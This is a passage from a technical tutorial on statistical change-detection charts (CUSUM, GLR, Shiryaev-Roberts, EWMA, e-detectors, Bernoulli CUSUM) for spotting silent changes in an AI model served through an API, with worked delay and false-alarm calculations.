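$$\mathrm{ARL}(0)\approx\frac{e^{6.166}-6.166-1}{0.5}=\frac{476.3-7.2}{0.5}\approx 938\text{ days}$$

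After a shift of one standard deviation, $\Delta=0.5$:

$$\mathrm{ARL}(1)\approx\frac{e^{-6.166}+6.166-1}{0.5}=\frac{5.168}{0.5}\approx 10.3\text{ days}$$

The second figure is the detection delay when the total is at zero on the day of the change. The textbook's numerical calculation gives 10.38. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked the approximation against 10,000 simulated runs for each setting and reported an error of at most 2%. Their tables support this only for small shifts. For a shift of 3.5 standard deviations with an ARL of 200, the formula gives a delay of 1.50 observations, while the simulations give 1.73.

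The routing fault from the first section is a shift of about 1.13 standard deviations. It adds 0.63 to the total on an average day, and Siegmund's formula gives a delay of 8.5 days. If fixed prompts halve the daily noise, the delay falls to a little over three days. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 38 days to detect, and a shift of a quarter takes 142.

Individual delays vary a good deal around these averages. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with an ARL of 500, the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation averaged about nine observations, with a standard deviation of five.

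After an alarm, the user investigates and restarts the chart. If the fault might still be there, the new chart can start from $h/2$ instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35. But it also lowers the ARL from 465 to 430, for a pair of charts that detects shifts in both directions.

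### Optimality and its assumptions

Page had no proof that his chart was the best one. Gary Lorden supplied the first in 1971. He compared all alarm rules whose ARL is at least some number $\gamma$ and judged each rule by its worst-case delay. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set it out, the rule with alarm time $T$ should minimise

$$\sup_{\nu\ge0}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[(T-\nu)^+\mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\bigr]$$

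The inner part is the expected delay given the scores up to the change. The criterion takes the scores that make this delay longest, and then the change date that does. For a CUSUM chart, the delay is longest when the total is zero at the time of the change, so the 10.3 days above is also the worst-case delay.

Lorden proved that no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

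when $\gamma$ is large, and that the CUSUM chart attains this. For the upper half of the proof, imagine that the user starts a new test every day, each comparing "the change began today" with "no change". Each test stops only if its summed log-likelihood ratio reaches $\log\gamma$. With an unchanged model, the chance that a given test ever stops is at most $1/\gamma$. Lorden showed that the average wait until the first of them stops is then at least $\gamma$ days, and this first stop is exactly the CUSUM alarm with threshold $\log\gamma$.

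For normal scores the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay if the user retunes the chart for the smaller shift. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL, so the user can make false alarms much rarer with a small increase in delay. In the running example, raising $h$ by one unit multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 and adds two days to the delay.

The formula is only first-order. Its ratio to the true delay approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows, but it can be well off for realistic values. With $\gamma=938$ and $\delta=1$ it gives $6.84/0.5=13.7$ days, more than the 10.3 that the chart achieves. The threshold that guarantees an ARL of at least 938 days, $h=\log 938=6.84$, is also cautious. By Siegmund's formula, it would give an ARL of about 6,000 days and a delay of 14.

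In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM chart has the smallest possible worst-case delay for every ARL, not only for large $\gamma$, if the threshold gives exactly that ARL.

These theorems rest on assumptions that a monitor of an endpoint can only partly meet:

- The scores are independent. A busy week on the provider's servers could make several days' scores low together.
- The user knows the distribution before the change. In practice it comes from a finite baseline, and the threshold has to allow for the error.
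- The user also knows the distribution after the change, although nobody knows in advance what an update will do.
- The change is sudden and lasts until the alarm. A fault that lasts two days may end before the total reaches $h$.

Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to relax in theory. Tze Leung Lai extended the first-order results to dependent data in 1998, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work. But the extended results require the chart to use the correct likelihood ratio for the dependent series, so they don't cover putting correlated scores straight into the formula for $S_t$.

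Xie and colleagues call Lorden's criterion pessimistic because it evaluates a rule under the worst possible scores before the change. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging over those scores instead, given that no false alarm has occurred. The CUSUM chart is still optimal to first order under Pollak's criterion, though other rules come closer to the exact optimum. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) defends Lorden's criterion on the practical grounds that it is the only one with strong optimality results for both known and partly known distributions.

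### When the size or direction is unknown

Page proposed running two charts for a score that can move either way, one on $z_t$ and one on $-z_t$, and taking the first alarm from either. The second chart doubles the rate of false alarms, so the ARL in the running example falls from 938 to about 469 days (465 by the textbook's numerical calculation). Raising $h$ from 5 to 5.7 restores the ARL to 938 days but lengthens the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift to 11.7 days. A distance score such as B3IT's needs only one chart, for increases.

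How quickly a chart detects a shift of a given size depends on $k$. The table gives the average delay in days for three one-sided charts, each with $h$ chosen so that Siegmund's formula yields an ARL of 938 days.

| $k$ | $h$ | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 31 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 38 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 77 | 14.2 | 3.3 |

Each chart is fastest at detecting the size of shift it is tuned for. A wrong guess about that size does little harm unless $k$ is too large, because a shift smaller than $k$ leaves the average step negative. *The CUSUM algorithm* (Granjon, 2014) therefore advises users who expect shifts of several sizes to tune for the smallest.

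*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) gives a theoretical reason to design the chart for the smallest shift worth catching. It treats the case where the user knows only a range of possible distributions before and after the change. Under suitable conditions, the best rule by Lorden's criterion is an ordinary CUSUM chart built for the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. With normal scores of known variance, that pair is the baseline and that smallest shift. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a chart designed for a larger shift would detect that shift sooner.

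A user can also run charts with several values of $k$ side by side. Three charts produce at most about three times as many false alarms as one, and usually fewer, because the same run of bad days tends to set off all of them.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart avoids the choice by maximising over the size of the shift as well as its date. For normal scores, the best-fitting shift since day $\nu$ is simply the average score since then, and the statistic becomes

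$$G_n=\max_{0\le\nu<n}\ \frac{\bigl(\sum_{t=\nu+1}^{n}z_t\bigr)^2}{2(n-\nu)}$$

On the first twelve values of the textbook series, the maximum is 6.84, at $\nu=7$. The GLR chart therefore locates the change correctly, while the CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ put it after observation 1. The GLR chart estimates the shift at 1.65 standard deviations, somewhat above the true 1.3.

Lorden showed that a GLR chart is optimal to first order for every shift size at once, within a broad class of distributions that includes the normal. It needs a higher threshold than a CUSUM chart for the same ARL, because searching over shift sizes creates more opportunities for false alarms. Granjon rejects the method for online use because it has no simple recursion and its computations grow with the length of the record. This is an obstacle for a signal with thousands of samples a second, but one score a day produces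 only 3,650 candidate dates in ten years, which a computer can check in an instant.

### Shiryaev-Roberts and exponentially weighted charts

The Shiryaev-Roberts chart adds up the evidence for all candidate dates, where the CUSUM chart keeps only the strongest. Its statistic is a sum of likelihood ratios, without the logarithm:

$$R_n=(1+R_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(X_n)},\qquad R_0=0,\qquad \text{alarm when } R_n\ge A$$

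The threshold $A$ is easy to set because it is a lower bound on the ARL, the average number of days until a false alarm. While the model stays the same, the average of $e^{\ell(X_n)}$ is 1, so $R_n$ grows by one a day on average. The ARL therefore equals the average value of $R_n$ at a false alarm, which is at least $A$.

To first order, Shiryaev-Roberts has the same detection delay as CUSUM. At a finer level, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, CUSUM is faster on average for changes soon after the start, and Shiryaev-Roberts is faster for late ones. Shiryaev-Roberts is also exactly optimal for changes in the distant future when the user restarts the chart after every false alarm, a setting that describes long-term monitoring of an endpoint fairly well. But the exact results again require known distributions, and Shiryaev-Roberts totals are harder to read because they are products of ratios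 and can grow by orders of magnitude within days.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart doesn't require likelihoods. It tracks $g_t=\lambda z_t+(1-\lambda)g_{t-1}$, an average that gives older scores less weight, and alarms when $g_t$ is too far from zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares two-sided EWMA, CUSUM and Shewhart charts by the average number of observations until an alarm. The Shewhart chart alarms when a single score is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

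| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA perform almost equally here, so choosing between them matters much less than choosing the score. Both detect small shifts far sooner than the Shewhart chart, which is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations but has more false alarms. The figures assume that each chart starts fresh at the change. In a long-running monitor, a run of unusually good days can push the EWMA well below zero, which delays detection of a later upward shift. The CUSUM total can't fall below zero, which limits this delay.

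Software can calculate these averages without an approximation formula like Siegmund's. The R package that Knoth describes in *Package 'spc'* covers CUSUM, EWMA and Shiryaev-Roberts charts for normally distributed scores, including cases where the mean drifts gradually.

### Page-Hinkley and slow declines

The charts so far measure every score against a fixed baseline. The Page-Hinkley test replaces the baseline mean with the running mean $\bar z_t$ of all scores up to and including the current day:

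$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-\bar z_t-k)$$

Using the running mean as the reference lets monitoring start without a separate baseline period, but scores from the changed model also enter the mean. After $n_0$ days at the old level and $m$ days at a level $\delta$ higher, the gap between the new level and the running mean is $\delta n_0/(n_0+m)$. With only ten days of history before the change, the gap falls to $\delta/2$ ten days after it.

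Granjon simulated a signal whose mean rose by one standard deviation after 1,000 samples, and re-estimated both the mean and the variance from all the data at each step. With a very high threshold of 100, the alarm came 278 samples after the change, compared with 201 for a chart that used the true mean and variance and the same threshold.

Slow declines are a more serious problem. Suppose a score worsens by 0.01 standard deviations a day for the first 100 days of monitoring, then levels off. In the running example, accuracy falls from 80% to about 77.2%. Without daily noise, a chart with a fixed baseline starts to rise on day 51, once the decline exceeds $k=0.5$, and alarms on day 82.

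The running mean falls half as fast as the score. On day 100 the score is 1.0 standard deviation below its starting level and the running mean is about 0.5 below, so the gap is 0.495, just short of $k$. From then on the gap shrinks, equaling $49.5/t$ on day $t$. Because the gap never reaches $k$, the Page-Hinkley total stays at zero when there is no noise.

Noise in real scores makes an alarm more likely for a while. Around day 100 the average step is close to zero, so an unlucky run of scores could well set off an alarm within a few weeks. If it doesn't, an alarm becomes less likely as the gap shrinks. A year after the decline ended, the gap is down to 0.11 standard deviations, and the chart's baseline nearly matches the lower accuracy. A user who cares about gradual deterioration should therefore keep at least one chart with a frozen baseline, and set its threshold to account for the uncertainty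 in that baseline.

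## Setting the threshold and keeping false alarms rare

With a threshold of $h=5$, the CUSUM chart in the running example has an ARL of 938 days. The ARL is only one of several measures of false-alarm control, and a chart can do well on one but poorly on another.

### What "false-alarm control" can mean

| Guarantee | What it limits when nothing has changed | Running example ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) |
|---|---|---|
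| Per-test error rate | the chance of an alarm on one given day | about 0.1% |
| ARL | the average wait for a false alarm, from below | 938 days |
| False-alarm probability within a period | the chance of any alarm in, say, a year | about 32% |
| Bound on ever alarming falsely | the chance of any alarm, however long the chart runs | none |

If each day's test has the same chance $p$ of a false alarm, independently of the other days, the ARL is $1/p$ and the chance of a false alarm within $T$ days is $1-(1-p)^T$. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give these conversions for Shewhart charts. A CUSUM total carries over from one day to the next, so the formulas don't hold exactly for it. With a high threshold, however, the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution:

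$$P(\text{false alarm within } T \text{ days}) \approx 1-e^{-T/\mathrm{ARL}}$$

In the running example, the average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is 938 days, so the chance of a false alarm within a year is $1-e^{-365/938}\approx 0.32$. Half of all such charts raise a false alarm within 650 days, which is shorter than the average because a few very long waits pull the average up. A user who wants at most a 5% chance in a year needs an ARL of about 7,100 days. By Siegmund's formula, this requires a threshold of $h=7$, which increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.3 days to 14.3.

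The last guarantee in the table is much stricter. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor $\alpha$-valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. No CUSUM chart with a fixed threshold achieves this for normally distributed scores, because a chance run of bad scores will eventually push it over the threshold.

### Repeating a 5% test

Many monitors apply an ordinary significance test to each new batch of data. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) explain in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* why this fails. If nothing has changed, the probability that none of $w$ independent tests at level $\alpha$ raises an alarm is $(1-\alpha)^w$. A daily 5% test therefore has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and 79% within 30 days.

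The formula doesn't apply if the tests share data, but repeated testing still makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose that every day the user tests the mean of all scores so far at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after ten days and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the user never stops. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling z-test repeated after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset.

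In earlier work, Ackerman and colleagues used a repeated test to detect when the images reaching a classifier changed. They later replaced it with a change point model, which compares the two parts of the history at every possible split and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold $h_t$. The thresholds are set by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm at step $t$, given none before, is always $\alpha$. This fixes the ARL at $1/\alpha$, so a user has to choose $\alpha$ with the ARL in mind. The customary 0.05 would produce a false alarm every 20 steps on average.

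Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year of daily tests, each test has a permitted error rate of 0.05/365, and a day's score has to be 3.64 standard deviations below the mean to raise an alarm. After a shift of one standard deviation, a score that low occurs about once in 240 days. The CUSUM chart with $h=7$ has the same yearly false-alarm probability and detects the shift in 14 days. The daily tests take longer because each one leaves out the evidence from earlier days.

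### Thirty days without a change

Developers usually test drift detectors on data that changes, so they learn little about false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on which nothing changed. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same census dataset, with 14 features per person. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 and repeated every run with five random seeds.

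The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring, did worst. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of values in each bin with the reference share, and Singh used the industry's usual alarm threshold of 0.2. The average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30, was:

| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
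| Classifier trained to tell new data from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI failed because its alarm threshold was fixed. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the PSI of an unchanged feature averages about 9 divided by the batch size. This is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just under the threshold, and 0.045 for a batch of 200. A threshold copied from another monitor is therefore unsafe unless the sample sizes match.

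A detector can also raise few false alarms because it is insensitive. When Singh gradually increased the age feature by up to 20 years, with batches of 200, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the affected days, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) never raised one.

Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but in the detailed results the counts with and without the correction are identical for every detector and batch size. The counts are also too low for uncorrected tests, since 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on about half of all days. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases. The paper also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

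The runs are too short to show that a detector has a long ARL. Five runs of 30 days give 150 days of data, and a detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a false-alarm rate of 2% a day, or an ARL of 50 days.

### Errors in the baseline

The ARL of 938 days is calculated as if the user knew the unchanged model's mean and standard deviation exactly. In practice, the user estimates both from a finite baseline. The mean of $n$ independent daily scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations. For ten days, that is 0.316 standard deviations, or 0.9 percentage points of accuracy in the running example.

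If the baseline happens to include some good days, the user might estimate the model's accuracy at 80.9% when it is really 80%. Every later score then looks 0.316 standard deviations too low. In Siegmund's formula, $\Delta$ becomes $0.316-0.5=-0.184$, and the ARL drops to 94 days. If the user instead underestimates the accuracy by the same amount, the ARL rises to about 17,600 days, but the chart takes 20 days instead of 10 to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

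| Baseline | Standard error of the mean | ARL if the mean is one standard error too high | ARL if it is one too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.316 | 94 days | 17,600 days |
| 50 days | 0.141 | 303 days | 3,300 days |
| 100 days | 0.100 | 415 days | 2,260 days |
| 500 days | 0.045 | 646 days | 1,380 days |

About one in six baseline means is off by at least one standard error in the direction that causes false alarms. Underestimating the standard deviation by 20%, which is quite likely after only ten days, also makes false alarms more frequent, reducing the ARL to about 180 days even when the mean is right.

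Lengthening the baseline helps only slowly, as the table shows, and an endpoint may not stay unchanged for 500 days. Gandy and Kvaløy found that the effect of estimating the baseline was still substantial with 1,000 past observations. They also show that setting the threshold so that the ARL is right on average over all possible baselines makes short ARLs more common. A few baselines with enormous ARLs dominate that average, so this correction lowers the threshold.

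Their own method aims for a chart that has at least the desired ARL with, say, 90% probability. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates the original sampling on a computer:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the baseline, and calculate the threshold that would give the desired ARL if these estimates were exact.
2. Treat the estimated distribution as the truth. Draw an artificial baseline of the same length from it, and calculate a threshold from that baseline alone, as in step 1.
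3. Calculate the threshold that a chart with the artificial baseline's mean and standard deviation would really need. This is possible because the truth is known in the simulation. Record how far the threshold from step 2 falls short.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, and raise the original threshold by enough to cover 90% of the shortfalls.

Gandy and Kvaløy tested this adjustment on CUSUM charts with a target ARL of 100. With baselines of 50 observations, more than a fifth of the unadjusted charts had an ARL below 50. About 90% of the adjusted charts reached the target, and detection was only slightly slower. If the scores aren't normal, the artificial baselines should be drawn at random from the real baseline scores, with replacement. In their tests, this worked well for skewed data, particularly with 500 observations, while the version that assumed a normal distribution missed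 its target.

A short baseline and a long target ARL require a higher threshold, which lengthens the detection delay. In the running example, with a known standard deviation, a 90% guarantee of an ARL of at least 938 days requires $h\approx 6.3$ after a 100-day baseline and $h\approx 14.9$ after a ten-day one. The delay for a shift of one standard deviation is then 13 days with the 100-day baseline and 30 days with the ten-day one.

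Self-starting charts, which Douglas Hawkins introduced in 1987, need almost no baseline. They compare each score with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier scores and allow for the uncertainty in both. If $\bar x_{n-1}$ and $s_{n-1}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the first $n-1$ scores, then

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{x_n-\bar x_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}}$$

follows Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom as long as nothing changes. The user converts it to the matching value of a standard normal distribution and enters that in an ordinary CUSUM chart. For independent normal scores the converted values are independent too, so the ARL is correct from the start. Like the Page-Hinkley test, however, these charts can miss a change that comes early or gradually.

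### Null runs

A null run applies the whole monitoring procedure to a model that has not changed, to see how often it reports a change anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes one in every measurement. The instrument measures a model's tendencies, such as whether it declines resources it doesn't need, accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests. For each of the first two, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model write six paraphrases of every question. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so the error calculation treats the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as independent units.

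Each model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On the questions about resources, the measured difference was typically about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for 1 of 40 on oversight and for none on harmful requests.

Kaplan also reports the minimum detectable drift, which is the change that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. For the resource questions, it ranged from about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer to about 11 for one whose answers varied more. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the model that classified their answers, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the classifier. Halving the minimum detectable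 drift takes four times as many questions.

These null tests compared answers collected under the same conditions. Readings of the unmodified model on different server instances varied by up to about 3 points, and Kaplan warns against interpreting differences of that size between servers as drift. Similarly, sending the 200 prompts to an API twice in a row shows how much the score varies within an hour, but not how much it varies between a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday. A user who hosts an open-weight model can be certain that it hasn't changed, but its servers won't behave like the provider's. The most relevant null data therefore come from ordinary baseline days that cover the range of conditions the monitor will run under.

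### Betting against the unchanged model

The methods so far need a distribution for the unchanged scores, either assumed or estimated. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) makes a much weaker assumption, an upper limit on the mean. It builds on the e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. If nothing has changed, the e-process has an average of at most 1 no matter when the user decides to stop.

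An e-process can be pictured as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the model has changed. Let $x$ be a score between 0 and 1 that rises when the model gets worse, and suppose that its mean is at most $m$ for the unchanged model. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$L=1+\lambda\left(\frac{x}{m}-1\right),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The average of $x/m$ is at most 1 for the unchanged model, so the average of $L$ is too, and the gambler can't expect to gain.

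Suppose the monitor draws 200 fresh prompts each day and bets on every answer, with $x=1$ for a wrong answer and $x=0$ for a right one. With $m=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.04$, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.16 and a right one by 0.96. If 20% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is $0.2\times1.16+0.8\times0.96=1$, so the bet is fair. After the routing fault from the first section, 23.2% of answers are wrong, and a typical day multiplies the wealth by about 1.85.

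By Ville's inequality, if the game is fair or unfavourable, the gambler's chance of ever turning one dollar into $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. If the monitor alarms when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 dollars, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the user checks after every answer.

This is a good test of whether the model differs from the baseline from the first day on, but it is poor at detecting later changes. A typical day without a change multiplies the wealth by 0.55, so after a month almost nothing is left to bet with. Shin and colleagues therefore give the gambler one extra dollar every day. With $L_t$ as the product of day $t$'s multipliers, the total wealth is

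$$M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0,\qquad \text{alarm when } M_t\ge 1/\alpha$$

This is an e-detector with the same form as the Shiryaev-Roberts chart, but with the bet in place of the likelihood ratio. A CUSUM version, $M_t=L_t\max(M_{t-1},1)$, tracks only the daily dollar that is now worth the most. When both versions use the threshold $1/\alpha$, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts version because it never alarms later than the CUSUM version.

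The threshold guarantees an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$ because, as in the Shiryaev-Roberts chart, the total grows by at most one dollar a day on average when there is no change. Here the argument doesn't require the scores to be normal or even independent. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) uses the same result to bound the average time to a false alarm for language-model systems that modify themselves.

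### What e-detectors cost and assume

With a threshold of 938, the e-detector in the example would need about ten days to detect the routing fault, compared with 8.5 for the CUSUM chart. The difference is small, but the e-detector used $\lambda=0.04$, the ideal bet for this fault. When the size of the change is unknown, the user can split each dollar among several values of $\lambda$, and the guarantee still holds for the total. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of values needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the distributions before and after the change.

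Shin and colleagues compared detection delays in simulations of yes-or-no data whose mean rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with a target ARL of 500 observations. A CUSUM chart set to the new mean had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A GLR chart without that information took up to 124. The e-detector needed only the assumption that the new mean lay between 0.51 and 0.99, and it still performed well overall. It detected late changes faster than the CUSUM chart, which is optimal only for the worst case.

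Detection takes much longer with the fixed prompts of the running example. The user can't bet on single answers, because a prompt that the model always gets wrong would break the 20% limit. The user can instead apply the same formula to the day's share of wrong answers, but even the largest permitted bet would need about five weeks to detect the routing fault. The guarantee covers every distribution of that share with a mean of at most 0.2, including one in which all 200 answers fail on one day in five. The bets have to allow for that case, although a real endpoint's scores vary far less.

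Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm slows detection further. As Shin and colleagues explain, the gambler's stakes must then total at most one dollar over the whole future, so the daily stakes eventually become very small. One possible rule stakes $1/(t(t+1))$ dollars on day $t$. With single-answer bets and a 5% bound, a routing fault that began after one year would take about 24 days to detect, and one that began after ten years would take about 32. Because the delay grows the later a fault begins, an ARL or a yearly false-alarm probability is a better target for a monitor with no planned end.

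E-detectors are also vulnerable to errors in the estimated baseline. The guarantee requires that the expected score, given whatever has happened so far, never exceeds $m$ while the model is unchanged. If $m=0.2$ comes from a ten-day baseline and the true share of wrong answers is 20.9%, an average day multiplies the wealth by 1.43 and the guarantee no longer holds. Raising $m$ to 21.1% would protect against this for about 90% of ten-day baselines, but it doubles the delay in detecting the routing fault to about three weeks.

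*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) avoids estimating $m$ by sending each new prompt to both the original model and the current one. A small neural network learns to bet on differences between their scores, and the test has a tolerance $\epsilon$ for differences too small to matter. This suits developers and people who host their own models, but a customer usually can't query the old model after a silent update.

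Real data can severely violate the assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) studied a related betting method for deciding when a forecasting system should adapt to new data. The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. On artificial exchangeable scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data streams, it raised one in all 135 runs, whereas Ville's inequality would have allowed about seven if the scores had been exchangeable. E-detectors also raised alarms in every run on the same streams, even with a threshold of 100,000.

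Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the real streams could have drifted. But the system also alarmed in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift, so its scores were not exchangeable even then. The experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible. Unlike this system, a monitor that only watches an API doesn't alter the model it measures, but its successive scores can still depend on each other through the provider's servers. Han and Qu recommend reporting a null run of the deployed monitor alongside any such guarantee.

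## Monitoring rare behaviours with few queries

In the running example, the daily share of correct answers is close to normally distributed because the model gets about 160 of 200 prompts right. Refusals are much rarer. A model that refuses 2% of requests produces, on average, about four refusals in 200 answers and fewer than one in a round of 40. Charts designed for normally distributed scores raise too many false alarms on such small counts, and every chart is slow to detect a change when there are few queries.

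### Why normal limits fail

Suppose the user sends 200 fresh prompts a day and the model refuses each with a probability of 2%. The daily count of refusals has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.98. A Shewhart chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations alarms at ten or more refusals. An unchanged model produces a count that high once in 134 days on average. If the counts were normally distributed, they would exceed the limit only once in 741 days, but their actual distribution has a longer upper tail.

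Raising the limit gives only coarse control of the ARL, which is 397 days at 11 refusals and about 1,290 at 12, with no values in between. CUSUM charts for yes-or-no data have a milder form of this problem, so *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses the lowest available ARL above its target of 500. The lower limit is useless because three standard deviations below the mean is a negative number of refusals. The chart would therefore not signal even if the provider removed a filter and refusals stopped.

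### The Bernoulli CUSUM

Reynolds and Stoumbos dropped the daily totals and updated the chart after every single answer. Let $p_0$ be the refusal rate of the unchanged model and $p_1$ the rate the user wants to detect. The log-likelihood ratio has only two possible values:

$$\ell(\text{refusal})=\log\frac{p_1}{p_0},\qquad \ell(\text{other answer})=\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The total $W_n=\max(0,\,W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n))$ then works as in any CUSUM chart. For a rate that doubles from 2% to 4%, each refusal adds 0.693 and each other answer subtracts 0.0206, so one refusal outweighs about 34 ordinary answers. After the change, the average gain per call is

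$$D(p_1\|p_0)=0.04\times0.693-0.96\times0.0206\approx0.0079$$

With an ARL of 100,000 calls and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0079 nats per call (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), Lorden's first-order formula gives a delay of $\log(100{,}000)/0.0079\approx1{,}450$ calls, or about a week at 200 calls a day.

As with normal scores, this overstates the delay. Siegmund's approximation, rewritten for log-likelihood ratios, gives

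$$\mathrm{ARL}\approx\frac{e^{x}-x-1}{D(p_0\|p_1)},\qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{e^{-x}+x-1}{D(p_1\|p_0)}$$

where $x$ is the threshold plus a small allowance for overshooting it, and $D(p_0\|p_1)=0.0063$ is the average loss per call before the change. An ARL of 100,000 calls requires $x=6.46$, and the delay is then about 690 calls.

| Schedule | ARL | First-order delay | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
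|---|---|---|---|
| 200 calls a day | 100,000 calls (500 days) | 1,450 calls (7 days) | 690 calls (3.5 days) |
| 40 calls a fortnight | 2,080 calls (2 years) | 960 calls (48 weeks) | 240 calls (12 weeks) |

For the slower schedule, the first-order formula gives a wait of nearly a year instead of three months. It also overestimates delays compared with published tables. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds calculated delays for a rate that rises from 1% to 2.5% when successive observations are slightly correlated. A Bernoulli CUSUM with an ARL of about 17,000 observations took an average of 473 observations to detect the rise, whereas the first-order formula gives 1,214.

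Even a 12-week detection delay means accepting about a 39% chance of a false alarm within a year, given an ARL of two years.

Grouping the answers into batches delays detection. In the same calculations, a Shewhart chart on batches of 100 needed 1,679 observations to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, while the Bernoulli CUSUM needed 848. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that their Bernoulli CUSUM also outperforms a CUSUM on the batch totals.

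Errors in the baseline can shorten the ARL here too. After ten days at 200 calls a day, a baseline estimate of 2% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the true rate is 2.4%, the ARL of the first chart in the table falls from 100,000 calls to about 13,000, or 65 days.

A single baseline rate is also the wrong model for fixed prompts, because some prompts draw refusals far more often than others. Hospitals have the same problem when monitoring deaths, since patients differ in risk. The risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives each case its own baseline probability $p_i$ and tests whether the odds of a bad outcome have risen by a common factor $R$. A refusal then adds $\log\frac{R}{1-p_i+Rp_i}$ to the CUSUM statistic, and any other answer adds $\log\frac{1}{1-p_i+Rp_i}$. For $R=2$, a refusal adds 0.69 if the prompt almost never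 drew refusals at baseline, but only 0.29 if it drew refusals half the time.

### Charts based on the gap between refusals

Another way to monitor rare events is to count the answers from one refusal to the next. At a 2% refusal rate the average gap is 50 answers, and shorter gaps suggest that the rate has risen. In *Cumulative probability control charts for geometric and exponential process characteristics*, Chan, Lin and colleagues recommend charting such gaps for low defect rates, where charts of proportions and counts work poorly.

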